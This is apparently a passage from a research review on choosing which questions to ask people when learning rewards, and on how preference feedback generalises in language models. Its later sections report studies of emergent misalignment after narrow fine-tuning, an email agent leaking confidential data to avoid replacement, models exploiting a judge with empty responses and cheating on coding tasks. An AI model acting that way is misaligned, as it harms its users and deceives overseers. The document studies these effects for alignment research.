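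People also need a way to decline a poor comparison. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained agents with several kinds of simulated teacher. On a difficult four-legged walking task, agents learned more from teachers who could skip a comparison or call it a tie than from a teacher who always correctly picked the better clip.

### Showing people situations that the agent has not visited

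The methods above choose among behaviours that the agent has already produced or could produce. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) instead presents a method that generates new behaviour for people to judge. The paper illustrates the need for this with the trolley problem, in which a train will hit people unless someone diverts it to another track, where it may hit others. Suppose every training case has either an empty track or fewer people on the current track than on the other. A rule that minimises deaths and a rule that forbids sacrificing one person to save others then lead to the same actions. To distinguish them, the system has to ask about a case with many people on the current track and a few on the other.

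Their method, ReQueST, starts by recording an agent that acts at random. From these recordings it trains a model of how the world behaves, which can generate situations and predict what follows from an action. ReQueST then searches for a hypothetical sequence of events *τ* that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

*J* is an acquisition function, *p*(*τ*) is the probability that the world model gives to the sequence, and *λ* sets how realistic the sequence has to be. ReQueST runs this search with four acquisition functions, to find sequences on which several reward models disagree, sequences unlike any that the person has labelled, sequences with the highest predicted reward, and sequences with the lowest. The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward models train on the new labels, and the cycle repeats. An agent uses the learned reward to plan its actions only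 after these cycles are finished.

Queries with the highest predicted reward show the person what the system currently rates best. In one task, an agent had to move across a square to a goal region while avoiding a trap. The initial examples showed neutral positions in the lower left and good ones at the goal, farther up and to the right. The reward model extrapolated from these and predicted even higher reward past the goal, so the first queries chosen for high predicted reward were in the far upper-right corner. The simulated user labelled them neutral, which corrected the mistake before any agent acted on it.

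In training, the agent started in the lower-left corner and rarely came near the trap, but in the test it started in the upper-right corner, close to the trap. ReQueST's reward model recognised 100% of the unsafe positions, and the agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared this with two methods that collected feedback only on behaviour in the training environment, one using random actions and the other using actions that the current reward model rated highly. Their reward models recognised none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

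Much of this advantage came from asking about places the agent had not visited. When the researchers used the world model to generate random queries too, the agent still did significantly worse than with ReQueST on a car-racing game, but on the navigation task it only learned more slowly. They also wrote the navigation task's world model by hand, so it covered the area around the trap from the start. A system that has to learn its world model may be unable to generate the situations that matter most. When the test started from the same place as training, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods, and sometimes did worse.

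The best value of *λ* depended on the task. The navigation task needed queries with no realism requirement, while car racing worked best with fully realistic ones, partly because strange images of a road are hard to label. All these results came from simulated users and three random seeds.

A system can also ask about the reward function itself. In 2018, Mindermann and colleagues introduced active inverse reward design, which learns from people's designs for a reward function instead of their labels on behaviour.

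### Asking about the worst plausible loss

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose questions by how badly the robot's current policy could perform. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, but several rewards usually fit the same demonstrations. A person who puts a vase in the middle of a table, for example, may want it in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a particular cup.

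The robot first samples many reward functions that fit the demonstrations. It adopts the policy *π* that is best under the most probable one. For every possible starting situation *s* and every sampled reward *R*, it then calculates how much it would lose if *R* were the true reward:

$$\mathrm{loss}(s, R) = V_R^{*}(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s)$$

The first term is the total reward from the best possible policy and the second is the total from the robot's own policy. For each situation, the robot takes the 95th percentile of the losses. It asks for help in the situation where this value is highest, and stops once the highest value falls below a limit the user has set.

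This rule ignores uncertainty that cannot affect the outcome. In one small grid, the robot did not know how people felt about blue cells or yellow cells. Every route from the rightmost starting positions crossed a blue cell. With a rule based on uncertainty about actions, the robot asked there twice. With the risk-aware rule, it asked its second question at a position next to a yellow cell, where the answer could change the route.

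Brown and colleagues tested the rule on simulated grids and on table-setting tasks in which a robot placed a vase or a spoon. Over 100 trials, its questions led to smaller placement errors than random ones. In one grid with a barrier, random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as the rule's questions to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. The advantage was much smaller on grids with 48 features spread over every cell, where almost any question was informative. On those grids, a rival method based on information gain learned more per question but took 866 seconds to choose each one, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-aware rule.

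The 95th-percentile loss can miss errors that have less than a 5% chance of happening. Suppose again that a mistake about brains causes a loss of 1,000. A system that is 90% sure that brains matter has a 10% chance of that loss, so its 95th-percentile loss is 1,000. If it is 96% sure, its 95th-percentile loss is zero, and the rule gives it no reason to ask. The rule also doesn't account for how often each situation will arise, so it would rank the wind question equal to the brains question when the system is 90% sure, and above it when the system is 96% sure.

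### Learning only the differences that change behaviour

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, come closest to choosing questions by their effect on later judgements. They start from the fact that different reward parameters often produce the same behaviour. In 2020, Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed asking people to choose between the best behaviours under two plausible rewards, selecting the pair where mistaking one reward for the other would lose the most reward. Ellis and colleagues report that this method found the best behaviour faster than choosing questions by information gain, but it requires an efficient way to work out the best behaviour for any reward.

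Their own method lets the designer supply a function *f* that measures how closely two reward functions agree in the ways that matter. Ideally, the system would choose the query that brings its learned reward closest to the true one. It does not know the true reward, so it uses its own plausible rewards in its place:

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid x)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{w,w' \sim p(w \mid x,y)}\big[f(R_w, R_{w'})\big]\Big]$$

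Here *w* and *w′* are two sets of reward parameters, drawn independently from the system's beliefs after it receives answer *y*. One represents the reward the system might learn, and the other represents the true reward. If all the rewards that remain plausible behave alike, even with different parameters, the score is at its maximum and the system has no reason to ask more questions.

Calculated directly, this would require a new set of samples for every possible answer to every query. Ellis and colleagues use Bayes' rule to rewrite it as

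$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \sum_y \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[p(y \mid x,w)\,p(y \mid x,w')\,f(R_w,R_{w'})\big]}{p(y \mid x)}$$

where *w* and *w′* now come from the system's current beliefs. The system can draw one set of samples and use it to score every query. The two probabilities give most weight to pairs of rewards that both predict the answer *y*. A query therefore scores well when rewards that agree on its answer also agree on later behaviour.

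In the wind-and-brains example, let *f* be the share of later questions on which two reward functions give the same judgement. Two plausible reward functions currently agree on 80.4% of them. The coin toss would leave this unchanged, a direct answer about wind would raise it to 82.9%, the indirect query about brains to 83.3%, and a direct answer about brains to 97.5%. EPIG ranks the queries in the same order and, like *f*, counts partial progress towards a changed decision.

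The designer can choose other versions of *f*. Ellis and colleagues tried one that checks whether two rewards predict the same answers to a set of comparisons, and another that checks whether they rank a set of behaviours in the same way. Both can use examples from the setting where the system will operate as the target distribution. A third version uses EPIC, an existing measure of the distance between rewards, which ignores differences that cannot change the best policy. Information gain is also a special case of the method, in which *f* depends only on the probability of the parameters.

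In all three of their experiments, the system asked questions in one setting and the researchers tested the learned reward in another. In the first, the reward was a weighted sum of 15 features. All 15 varied smoothly around zero in the question setting, but 10 of them were always close to −1 or +1 in the test setting. The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 randomly generated rewards. Both versions of *f* they tested, one for predicted answers and one for rankings, beat information gain on both measures.

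The second experiment simulated a robot arm feeding a patient. The system had to learn where to hold the spoon by asking about the movements of a Sawyer arm, and the researchers tested what it had learned on a different model, a Jaco. All three versions of *f* beat information gain on all three measures over 100 runs.

For the third, Ellis and colleagues used comments from two Reddit forums. The system asked which comments on a veterinary forum were better written, and had to predict preferences on a philosophy forum. The researchers described each comment by its sentiment, readability and relevance to the original post, and generated 50 random sets of weights to represent different views of good writing. Both tested versions of *f* again beat information gain. Surprisingly, the version for predicted answers ended up better at rankings than the version for rankings. The researchers suggest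 this may be because the method plans only one question ahead.

Across these tests, the method improved on information gain by up to 85%. This is good evidence that choosing queries for the test setting helps a learned reward transfer to it. The researchers did not compare their method with random queries, so the experiments do not show how much human effort it would save over them. They also gave the system representative examples from the test setting, and such examples may be hard to obtain for future moral questions.

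### Small rewards and simulated answers

The rewards in these experiments are much simpler than human values. The feeding robot had to learn a single position, and the Reddit system only the weights of a short list of features. None of those features measured whether a comment was true, so no question could have taught the system that a person cared about truth. The researchers generated each true reward from the same features that the learner used, which guaranteed that the learner could represent it.

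The simulated people were similarly convenient. Ellis and colleagues drew the simulated answers from a formula like Bradley–Terry and set the noise so that about 95% of them matched the true reward. Lee and colleagues compared agents that all chose their questions by disagreement, and found that they often performed poorly when a simulated teacher gave wrong answers, for example by reversing one answer in ten.

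In Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on one walking task where they were more useful, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. In the Atari game Q\*bert, agents trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. An acquisition function that assumes the same error rate for every clip would not account for some clips being more confusing than others.

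The number of reward parameters is a further obstacle, because Ellis and colleagues' method needs samples from the system's beliefs about them. Sampling is manageable for 15 weights, but Ellis and colleagues leave neural networks with many parameters to future work.

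## Does choosing the questions help when training language models?

Researchers have tested active selection on language models repeatedly since 2024, and the results conflict. In some experiments it matched training on a standard dataset while using a sixth as many labels, but in others it did no better than choosing pairs at random.

### How developers select pairs

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical cycle. For each prompt in a batch, 30 open-weight language models write candidate responses. A reward model predicts a score for every response and estimates how uncertain that score is. A selection rule picks two of the responses, a judge decides which is better, and the reward model trains on all the judge's decisions so far before the next batch begins. The developers then use the finished dataset to fine-tune a language model with DPO,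 or to train a new reward model.

Other methods take every candidate response from the model being trained, so the questions change as the model does. Some also choose the prompts. *AERO* (2026) sends a prompt to the labeller when an ensemble of reward models disagrees about it, and uses the ensemble's own labels for the rest. This reduces the number of labels needed from the labeller, but if the whole ensemble shares a mistake, training on its labels will reinforce that mistake.

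### Estimating uncertainty in a large model

A selection rule should favour pairs with high epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that more data could remove, unlike noise in the answers. Measuring it properly would require many plausible versions of the reward model. Training hundreds of separate models with billions of parameters would take too much compute, so researchers use substitutes that need less.

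Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, attached an ensemble of 100 small output networks to one Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Each network turns the model's internal representation of a response into a slightly different score. For every prompt, the system generates 16 responses and asks about the pair with the highest

$$\mathrm{Var}_k\big[p_k(A \succ B)\big]$$

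where *p*ₖ is the probability that network *k* gives to a person choosing *A*. This is the disagreement rule of Christiano and colleagues with 100 reward models instead of three, and it adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The lowest-scoring pair was "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-scoring pair was "positive" against "Neutral."

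All 100 networks use the same representation as input, so they all miss whatever it fails to capture. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from different pretraining runs often ranked different responses highest. An ensemble built on a single pretraining run cannot reveal that kind of disagreement.

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) freeze the language model and learn only a linear function of its final representation. This lets them calculate a confidence interval for the difference in score between any two responses. Bayesian versions of this approach put a probability distribution over the same linear weights. Both assume that some linear function of the representation gives the true preferences. If the representation barely encodes whether a figure has a brain, the interval can be narrow and still exclude the true difference.

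A third approach uses gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would move if it trained on a pair. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, compute them only for a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of trainable weights added to the model, and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. Their score is

$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}$$

where *g* is the difference between the gradients for the two responses and *V* accumulates the gradients of the pairs already chosen. A pair scores highly if it would move the model in a direction that earlier queries did not. The supporting proof covers very wide, fully connected networks, and one of its steps remains unproved for transformers, the architecture of nearly all language models.

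A question with a novel gradient may not yield a useful answer, because the model may already have the right preference. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore multiply the gradient's novelty by the gap between the model's current preference and the answer that a separate adapter predicts. The adapter is the weak point because it starts with at most 150 labels.

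Unlike EPIG, these scores don't include a separate target distribution. They can identify a pair that would teach the model something new, but they can't measure whether what it learns will matter later.

### Experiments with large savings

Melikidze and colleagues compared selection rules on the prompts of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using an AI judge instead of people. On each resulting dataset, they trained a reward model and used DPO to fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters. They tested the fine-tuned models on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. The table gives the gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers treat differences of at least 0.008 after DPO, and 0.02 for reward models, as significant.

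| How the rule picks a pair | Responses judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Large plausible gap in quality (DRTS) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest optimistic gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Large Qwen model against small one, no judge | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

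With 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs, the two rules that selected for large gaps in quality produced better fine-tuned models than random selection did with 60,000. After DPO, selecting the most uncertain comparison gave worse results than random selection.

The last row suggests why. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes that the larger model's response is better. This rule involves no questions, yet it gave the largest gain after DPO. Much of the benefit in fine-tuning therefore seems to come from showing the model clear contrasts, rather than from learning anything new about the judge's preferences. A reward model does have to learn those preferences, and the same rule did far worse than random selection when used to train one. The savings were also smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 well-chosen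 labels to match the full dataset.

Lin and colleagues tested their gradient method on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. In each round, the method chose 50 pairs out of 3,000. Reward models trained on human preferences supplied the labels and scored the results. The chosen pairs generally led to higher scores than random pairs or pairs picked by two earlier methods. However, the methods scored similarly in one of the tests with the largest model, and Lin and colleagues expect smaller differences with larger models and very noisy data.

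They also found that which data are most useful depends on the model. They fine-tuned two copies of a Gemma model on different examples, then trained both on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that worked best for one copy worked worst for the other. A developer therefore cannot use a single list of the best questions for every model.

Asghari and colleagues report the largest reduction in labels. Their system needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match standard training with 200,000, and they extrapolate to a thousandfold reduction at a million labels. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices. The standard method collected all its comparisons from the original model, whereas the new system updated itself after every 64 answers and used a modified training rule. They credit both the continuous updating and the selection of pairs with large gains, so selection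 alone does not explain the tenfold reduction.

### Experiments in which random selection did as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared ways of selecting pairs while keeping everything else the same. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples for each of three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. They trained for 625 steps per run and used three random seeds. They measured the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to GPT-5.

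Their tables cover 27 combinations of task, judge and model. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of them and active selection in 10, though many of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. Random selection was ahead in all six combinations judged by a GPT-5 model, by 3 to 19 percentage points. In one of these, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached a win rate of 54.7% with random pairs and 49.0% with actively selected ones, where 50% means no improvement. Active selection also took 20 times as long per round.

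Active selection sometimes prevented training from making a model much less accurate on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. When Gemma was trained for harmlessness with DeBERTa as the judge, its accuracy fell by an average of 12 points with random pairs and 0.4 with chosen ones. But when Llama was trained to follow instructions with the same judge, it lost 9 points with chosen pairs and gained 1 with random ones.

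Vu and colleagues reran Lin and colleagues' method on other data. Each method received 1,800 labels, each for a single objective such as helpfulness or harmlessness. On a safety dataset with those two objectives, Lin and colleagues' method earned a lower average reward than random selection with all three models (8.56 against 9.37, 5.46 against 8.27, and 9.31 against 9.42). It made the Qwen model more harmless but less helpful. On datasets with four and five objectives, the two methods performed almost equally.

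Vu and colleagues' own method got a higher average reward than random selection in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Its average reward fell in all nine when they barred it from choosing pairs on which the objectives conflicted. Only conflicting pairs show how much weight a judge gives each objective, because a judge who cares about both helpfulness and harmlessness will prefer a response that is better on both, whatever the weights.

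### Near-ties or clear contrasts

Zhao and Jun provide a theory of which pairs to label. They ask how many labels a learner needs to predict the preferred response in every pair in a fixed pool. A wide confidence interval does no harm if it lies entirely on one side of zero, because the preferred response is already clear. Their rule therefore picks the pair with the highest

$$D(z) - |\hat{s}(z)|$$

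where *D*(*z*) is half the width of the interval for pair *z*, and *ŝ*(*z*) is the estimated difference in score. This is how much the interval must shrink before it excludes zero.

Suppose the pool contains *d* unrelated pairs, and all have a clear winner except one, whose responses differ in score by only *ε*. A rule based only on the width of the intervals spreads its labels almost evenly and needs a number of labels proportional to *d*/*ε*². Zhao and Jun's rule stops sampling the clear pairs early, so the number it needs is proportional to *d* + 1/*ε*². With 100 pairs and an *ε* of 0.1, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and Zhao and Jun's needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

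Choosing questions with the rule led to better predictions of preferences in held-out pairs than choosing them at random or with four other rules. The test covered 50 runs on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, which contains recorded human choices.

This theory favours near-ties, while Melikidze and colleagues got their best results from large gaps, because the two projects have different goals. Zhao and Jun count a mistake on a near-tie as much as any other mistake, so they need labels on near-ties. DPO makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other one, so a clear contrast gives it a strong signal even if everybody could have predicted which one people would prefer.

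A system could pursue either goal without settling important values. The email assistant could spend hundreds of labels on two equally good ways to sign off, or confirm hundreds of times that people prefer an apology to an insult. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, come closer to choosing questions by their value of information. They prove that some common exploration methods can run for an extremely long time without resolving the most informative differences in reward, and propose asking about the differences that matter most for improving the model's behaviour.

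### Why the results conflict

The rule that Oh and colleagues tested is part of the explanation. It first selects the prompts where the model's responses vary most, then picks the pairs with the largest difference in the model's own implied scores, which are the pairs the model ranks most confidently. *CoAct* (2026) attributes the opposite rule, which picks the least certain pairs, to the same 2024 work by Muldrew and colleagues. Lin and colleagues argue that picking confident pairs can help early in training, when many confident predictions are wrong, but later mostly confirms what the model has learned. Oh and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence against asking about uncertain pairs. But Melikidze and colleagues tested a rule that picks uncertain pairs, and it also did worse than random selection after DPO.

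Oh and colleagues suggest two other causes. Pretrained models may have little left to learn from preference labels, and a model's own responses may be so informative that a random sample is good enough. The second explanation fits the difference from Melikidze and colleagues, whose 30 models produced responses of very uneven quality, so a selection rule had more room to improve on a random sample. It also fits Clarke's finding that selection helped most when copies of a single pair filled half the pool. But Oh and colleagues did not vary the strength of pretraining or the variety of the pool on its own, so neither explanation has been tested directly. The models trained in these experiments had at most 9 billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently.

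Noisy answers may be another cause, since uncertainty sampling favours pairs so close that people choose between them almost at random. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) found that choosing the prompts with the most uncertain preferences consistently did worse than uniform sampling, although the task was to rank finished models rather than train one. Noise is not the whole explanation, because the rule in Melikidze and colleagues' table selects pairs with wide confidence intervals rather than pairs with even odds.

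AI judges make all of these comparisons harder to interpret. Apart from Zhao and Jun's recorded choices, the labels in these experiments came from reward models or language models. Lin, Asghari, Oh and their colleagues also used the same judge to train a model and to score it, so a model could improve its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes. In an extreme case, Oh and colleagues trained a Gemma model for 500 steps against a safety reward model called Beaver. All 16 responses they sampled from it were empty, but its win rate was above 70%. If a judge can rate empty responses above answers, a difference of a few points in win rate is poor evidence for either way of choosing pairs.

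### When the labelled cases are not a random sample

Active selection changes what the training data represent. Suppose 90% of the assistant's emails are routine and 10% are delicate. People prefer the shorter reply in 80% of routine emails but only 30% of delicate ones, so they prefer it in 75% of emails overall. If the system chooses questions so that delicate emails make up 80% of the labels, the shorter reply will win only 40% of the labelled comparisons. A model that fits a single length preference to these labels would favour longer replies.

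Weighting the answers can correct this. In the example, each routine email should count 4.5 times (0.9/0.2) and each delicate email one-eighth of a time (0.1/0.8), which restores the 75%. This works only if the system sometimes asks about every kind of email, because weighting can't make up for answers it never collected. A large model can also learn separate preferences for the two kinds of email, which reduces the problem but does not remove it when there are few labels. If the aim is to judge well on a chosen set of important cases, the weights should reflect the mix of those cases instead of the everyday mix of emails.

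A second problem arises when earlier answers determine the next question. If the first few answers about a pair are, by chance, clearly wrong, the system may treat that pair as settled and never ask about it again. The guarantee behind Zhao and Jun's confidence intervals therefore holds only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on previous answers. The most rigorous version of their method uses the first set of answers only to decide which questions to ask. It then collects new answers to all of those questions and fits the final reward model to them, which nearly doubles the number of labels. Their simpler rule skips this step and loses the guarantee.

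### Tests on unfamiliar cases

Most of these experiments, including those by Asghari, Lin, Vu and their colleagues, tested models on new prompts of the same kind as those used to collect feedback. Zhao and Jun also used their reward models to choose among eight responses written by a different language model. Their rule tended to pick better responses than the alternatives did, though some of the differences could be due to chance. Oh and colleagues added seven standard tests, but these measure whether a model kept its knowledge and reasoning ability, not how its values generalised.

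Melikidze and colleagues gave generalisation the strongest test, using benchmarks that differ substantially from the prompts they used for labelling. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the gain was 0.056 with random pairs, 0.018 with the most uncertain pairs and 0.143 with DRTS. The choice of pairs can affect how well truthfulness carries over to unfamiliar questions. However, the AI judge had scored every response for truthfulness, so the labels covered that value directly. The result does not show that active selection can find and settle a value that the labels left open.

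Some evidence from image recognition suggests that choosing which examples people label can help a model on cases unlike those seen in training. In *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, Bai, Du and colleagues (2024) asked people to label a few informative images from the environment where a classifier would operate. On images with added visual noise, the classifier's accuracy was 5.82% higher than the best earlier method's. But the method selected these images from a supply taken from the new environment, and a developer has no such supply of the moral decisions that an AI system will face years later.

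A direct test for values would give two copies of a language model the same number of human labels. One copy would receive labels on random cases, and the other on cases chosen for their expected effect on a stated set of later judgements. The researchers would then compare the copies on cases that separate features which always occurred together in the labelled data, such as looking happy and having a mind. None of these experiments made that comparison.

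## How does feedback on some cases change a model's values in others?

To score a query by its effect on later judgements, a system has to predict how a model will generalise from the answer. Since 2025, researchers have studied this by training language models on one kind of case and testing them on others. They have found that the same feedback can lead to different values, depending on what the model learned beforehand and whether the feedback comes with reasons.

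### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for Python code with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect now known as emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training data contained secure code, or insecure code presented as educational. Code with a deliberate flaw may look much the same in a security lesson as in a reply to someone who wanted working software, but the two contexts suggest different things about the assistant that wrote it.

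In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set of answers at a time and tested it on 44 prompts that might reveal malicious or unethical tendencies. Wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every field, while correct answers did not. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

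Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The misalignment spread to other topics even though a score carries far less information than a written answer. It was substantially worse in a version of o3-mini that had received no safety training. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on written answers instead, earlier safety training made no meaningful difference to the misalignment.

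Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This tool separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Among 2.1 million features, they found one for a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text linked to those features, and the results repeatedly included stories about villains and domination. How training on bad advice about cars affects a model may therefore depend partly on the fiction in its pretraining data.

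A small amount of feedback can also reverse the change. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 benign examples to suppress the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code.

People's associations may be a poor guide to how feedback generalises. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to support particular teams, expecting some to become more liberal and others more conservative. On nine political questions, the models did not move in the predicted directions, although they occasionally gave radical answers.

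### Different values from identical feedback

The cheese experiment described earlier comes from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). A model spec is a developer's document describing how a model should behave, and midtraining is an extra training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences but different explanations for them. One attributed the preferences to a commitment to affordable goods and the other to support for American culture.

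Next, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on synthetic documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second. The 6,400 pro-America documents, which are in the public dataset collection *Model Spec Midtraining*, include mock surveys, product reviews and podcast transcripts. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same chat transcripts, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

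The first copy then favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Copies that received the documents but no cheese transcripts showed weaker effects, so the transcripts seem to have strengthened whichever value the documents had linked to them.

The documents named Llama and explicitly described it as an assistant that judges cheese by whether it supports American industry. The experiment therefore shows that developers can supply the reason behind ambiguous feedback, but it doesn't measure how often two models would interpret the same feedback so differently without such documents.

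Bayes' rule shows why the earlier training matters. Suppose a model considers only two explanations for the cheese preferences, affordability and patriotism, and both predict those preferences equally well. The feedback then leaves the odds between them unchanged. A model that starts 90% confident in affordability stays at 90%, and one that starts at 10% stays at 10%, however many such preferences it sees.

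A better query would compare an expensive American cheese with a cheap imported one. Suppose that, under either explanation, the person would pick the matching cheese 95% of the time, and that they pick the American one. The first model's confidence in affordability falls by 58 percentage points, from 90% to 32%, while the second's falls by only 9, from 10% to 0.6%. Language models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and Li and colleagues did not try such a query, but an active learner should find questions like this.

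They also tested midtraining on a more serious problem. A model working as a company's email agent discovered that the company might replace it, and could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential information. The fine-tuning data contained only conversations with one user message and one reply. The table compares how often the models took harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
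|---|---|---|
| Before the alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining on the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining alone fell far short of the combined result, but it reduced the fine-tuning data needed for a given result by a factor of about 40 in Qwen2.5-32B and between 10 and 60 in Qwen3-32B. With enough fine-tuning conversations that included reasoning, however, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero without midtraining. The spec also discussed self-preservation at length, so the documents covered the issue behind the test, even though the fine-tuning conversations did not resemble the test.

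### Two OpenAI studies of how far the effects reach

Two studies from OpenAI in 2026 measured how far alignment training carries over to unfamiliar cases, and got very different results. The first, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, describes an experiment with three copies of a model the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose the aligned action in fictional scenarios, another on the same number about AI systems that chose the misaligned action, and the third on neither set. All three then learned to reason about mathematics, code and similar problems, without any safety training.

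On the multiple-choice questions that the documents' scenarios came from, the copies ranked as expected. The copy trained on stories of aligned AI was the most aligned, and the copy trained on stories of misaligned AI was the least. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook. In tests of ordinary conversation, these two copies mostly scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the third. On one of these tests, the copy trained on stories of misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on stories of aligned AI. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

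In the second study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good behaviour directly. They generated difficult conversations in twelve fields to test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and wrote specific grading criteria for each conversation. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations, then compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of ordinary training.

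The new model did better on 44 of 53 out-of-distribution benchmarks, and its average score across all 53 rose by 9.1 percentage points. It was significantly better on 30 benchmarks and significantly worse on 3, in the statistical sense. In a stricter test, the researchers used only conversations about health, and the resulting model still improved on 17 of 19 benchmarks unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

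Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained a third model on the original mix of conversations, but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The effect therefore depended on the standard used to judge the answers, not only on the choice of cases.

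Part of the improvement may come from caution, since the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model. But on the questions that both models answered, the trait-trained model still scored higher in 19 of 20 tests. It is harder to tell how much the tests differed from the training data. Cheating on a coding task and inventing a medical citation look different, but both involve dishonesty, which the training data covered.

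The two studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why one effect lasted and the other faded. One used stories about AI systems, followed by a long period of training on other things. The other rewarded the model's own behaviour as part of the final stage of training. OpenAI's negative result does not contradict Li and colleagues, because OpenAI's model never received the alignment fine-tuning that made their documents effective.

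Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that earlier training can change the effect of bad feedback. They fine-tuned two models to give unsafe medical advice, then scored them on questions about their goals and behaviour. The score fell by 0.46 in a model that had received no reinforcement learning, but by only 0.07 in the trait-trained model. Because the first model had received no reinforcement learning of any kind, ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided some of the same protection.

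Good values can have unwelcome side effects too. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite evidence that training a model to be more empathetic can make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories. To study such effects systematically, they trained four models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, one value at a time, and measured the effect on 66 values. If a model follows value *B* in a fraction *a* of test cases before training on value *A*, and in a larger fraction *a′* afterwards, their measure of the effect is

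$$G(A,B) = \frac{a' - a}{1 - a}$$

For example, a rise from 40% to 70% scores 0.5, because it closes half the remaining gap. A fall is divided by the starting rate *a* instead, so a model that stops following *B* altogether scores −1. A developer could use a grid of these scores to see which values a lesson affects, if the scores could be estimated without training a new model for each one.

### Verdicts, reasons and rules

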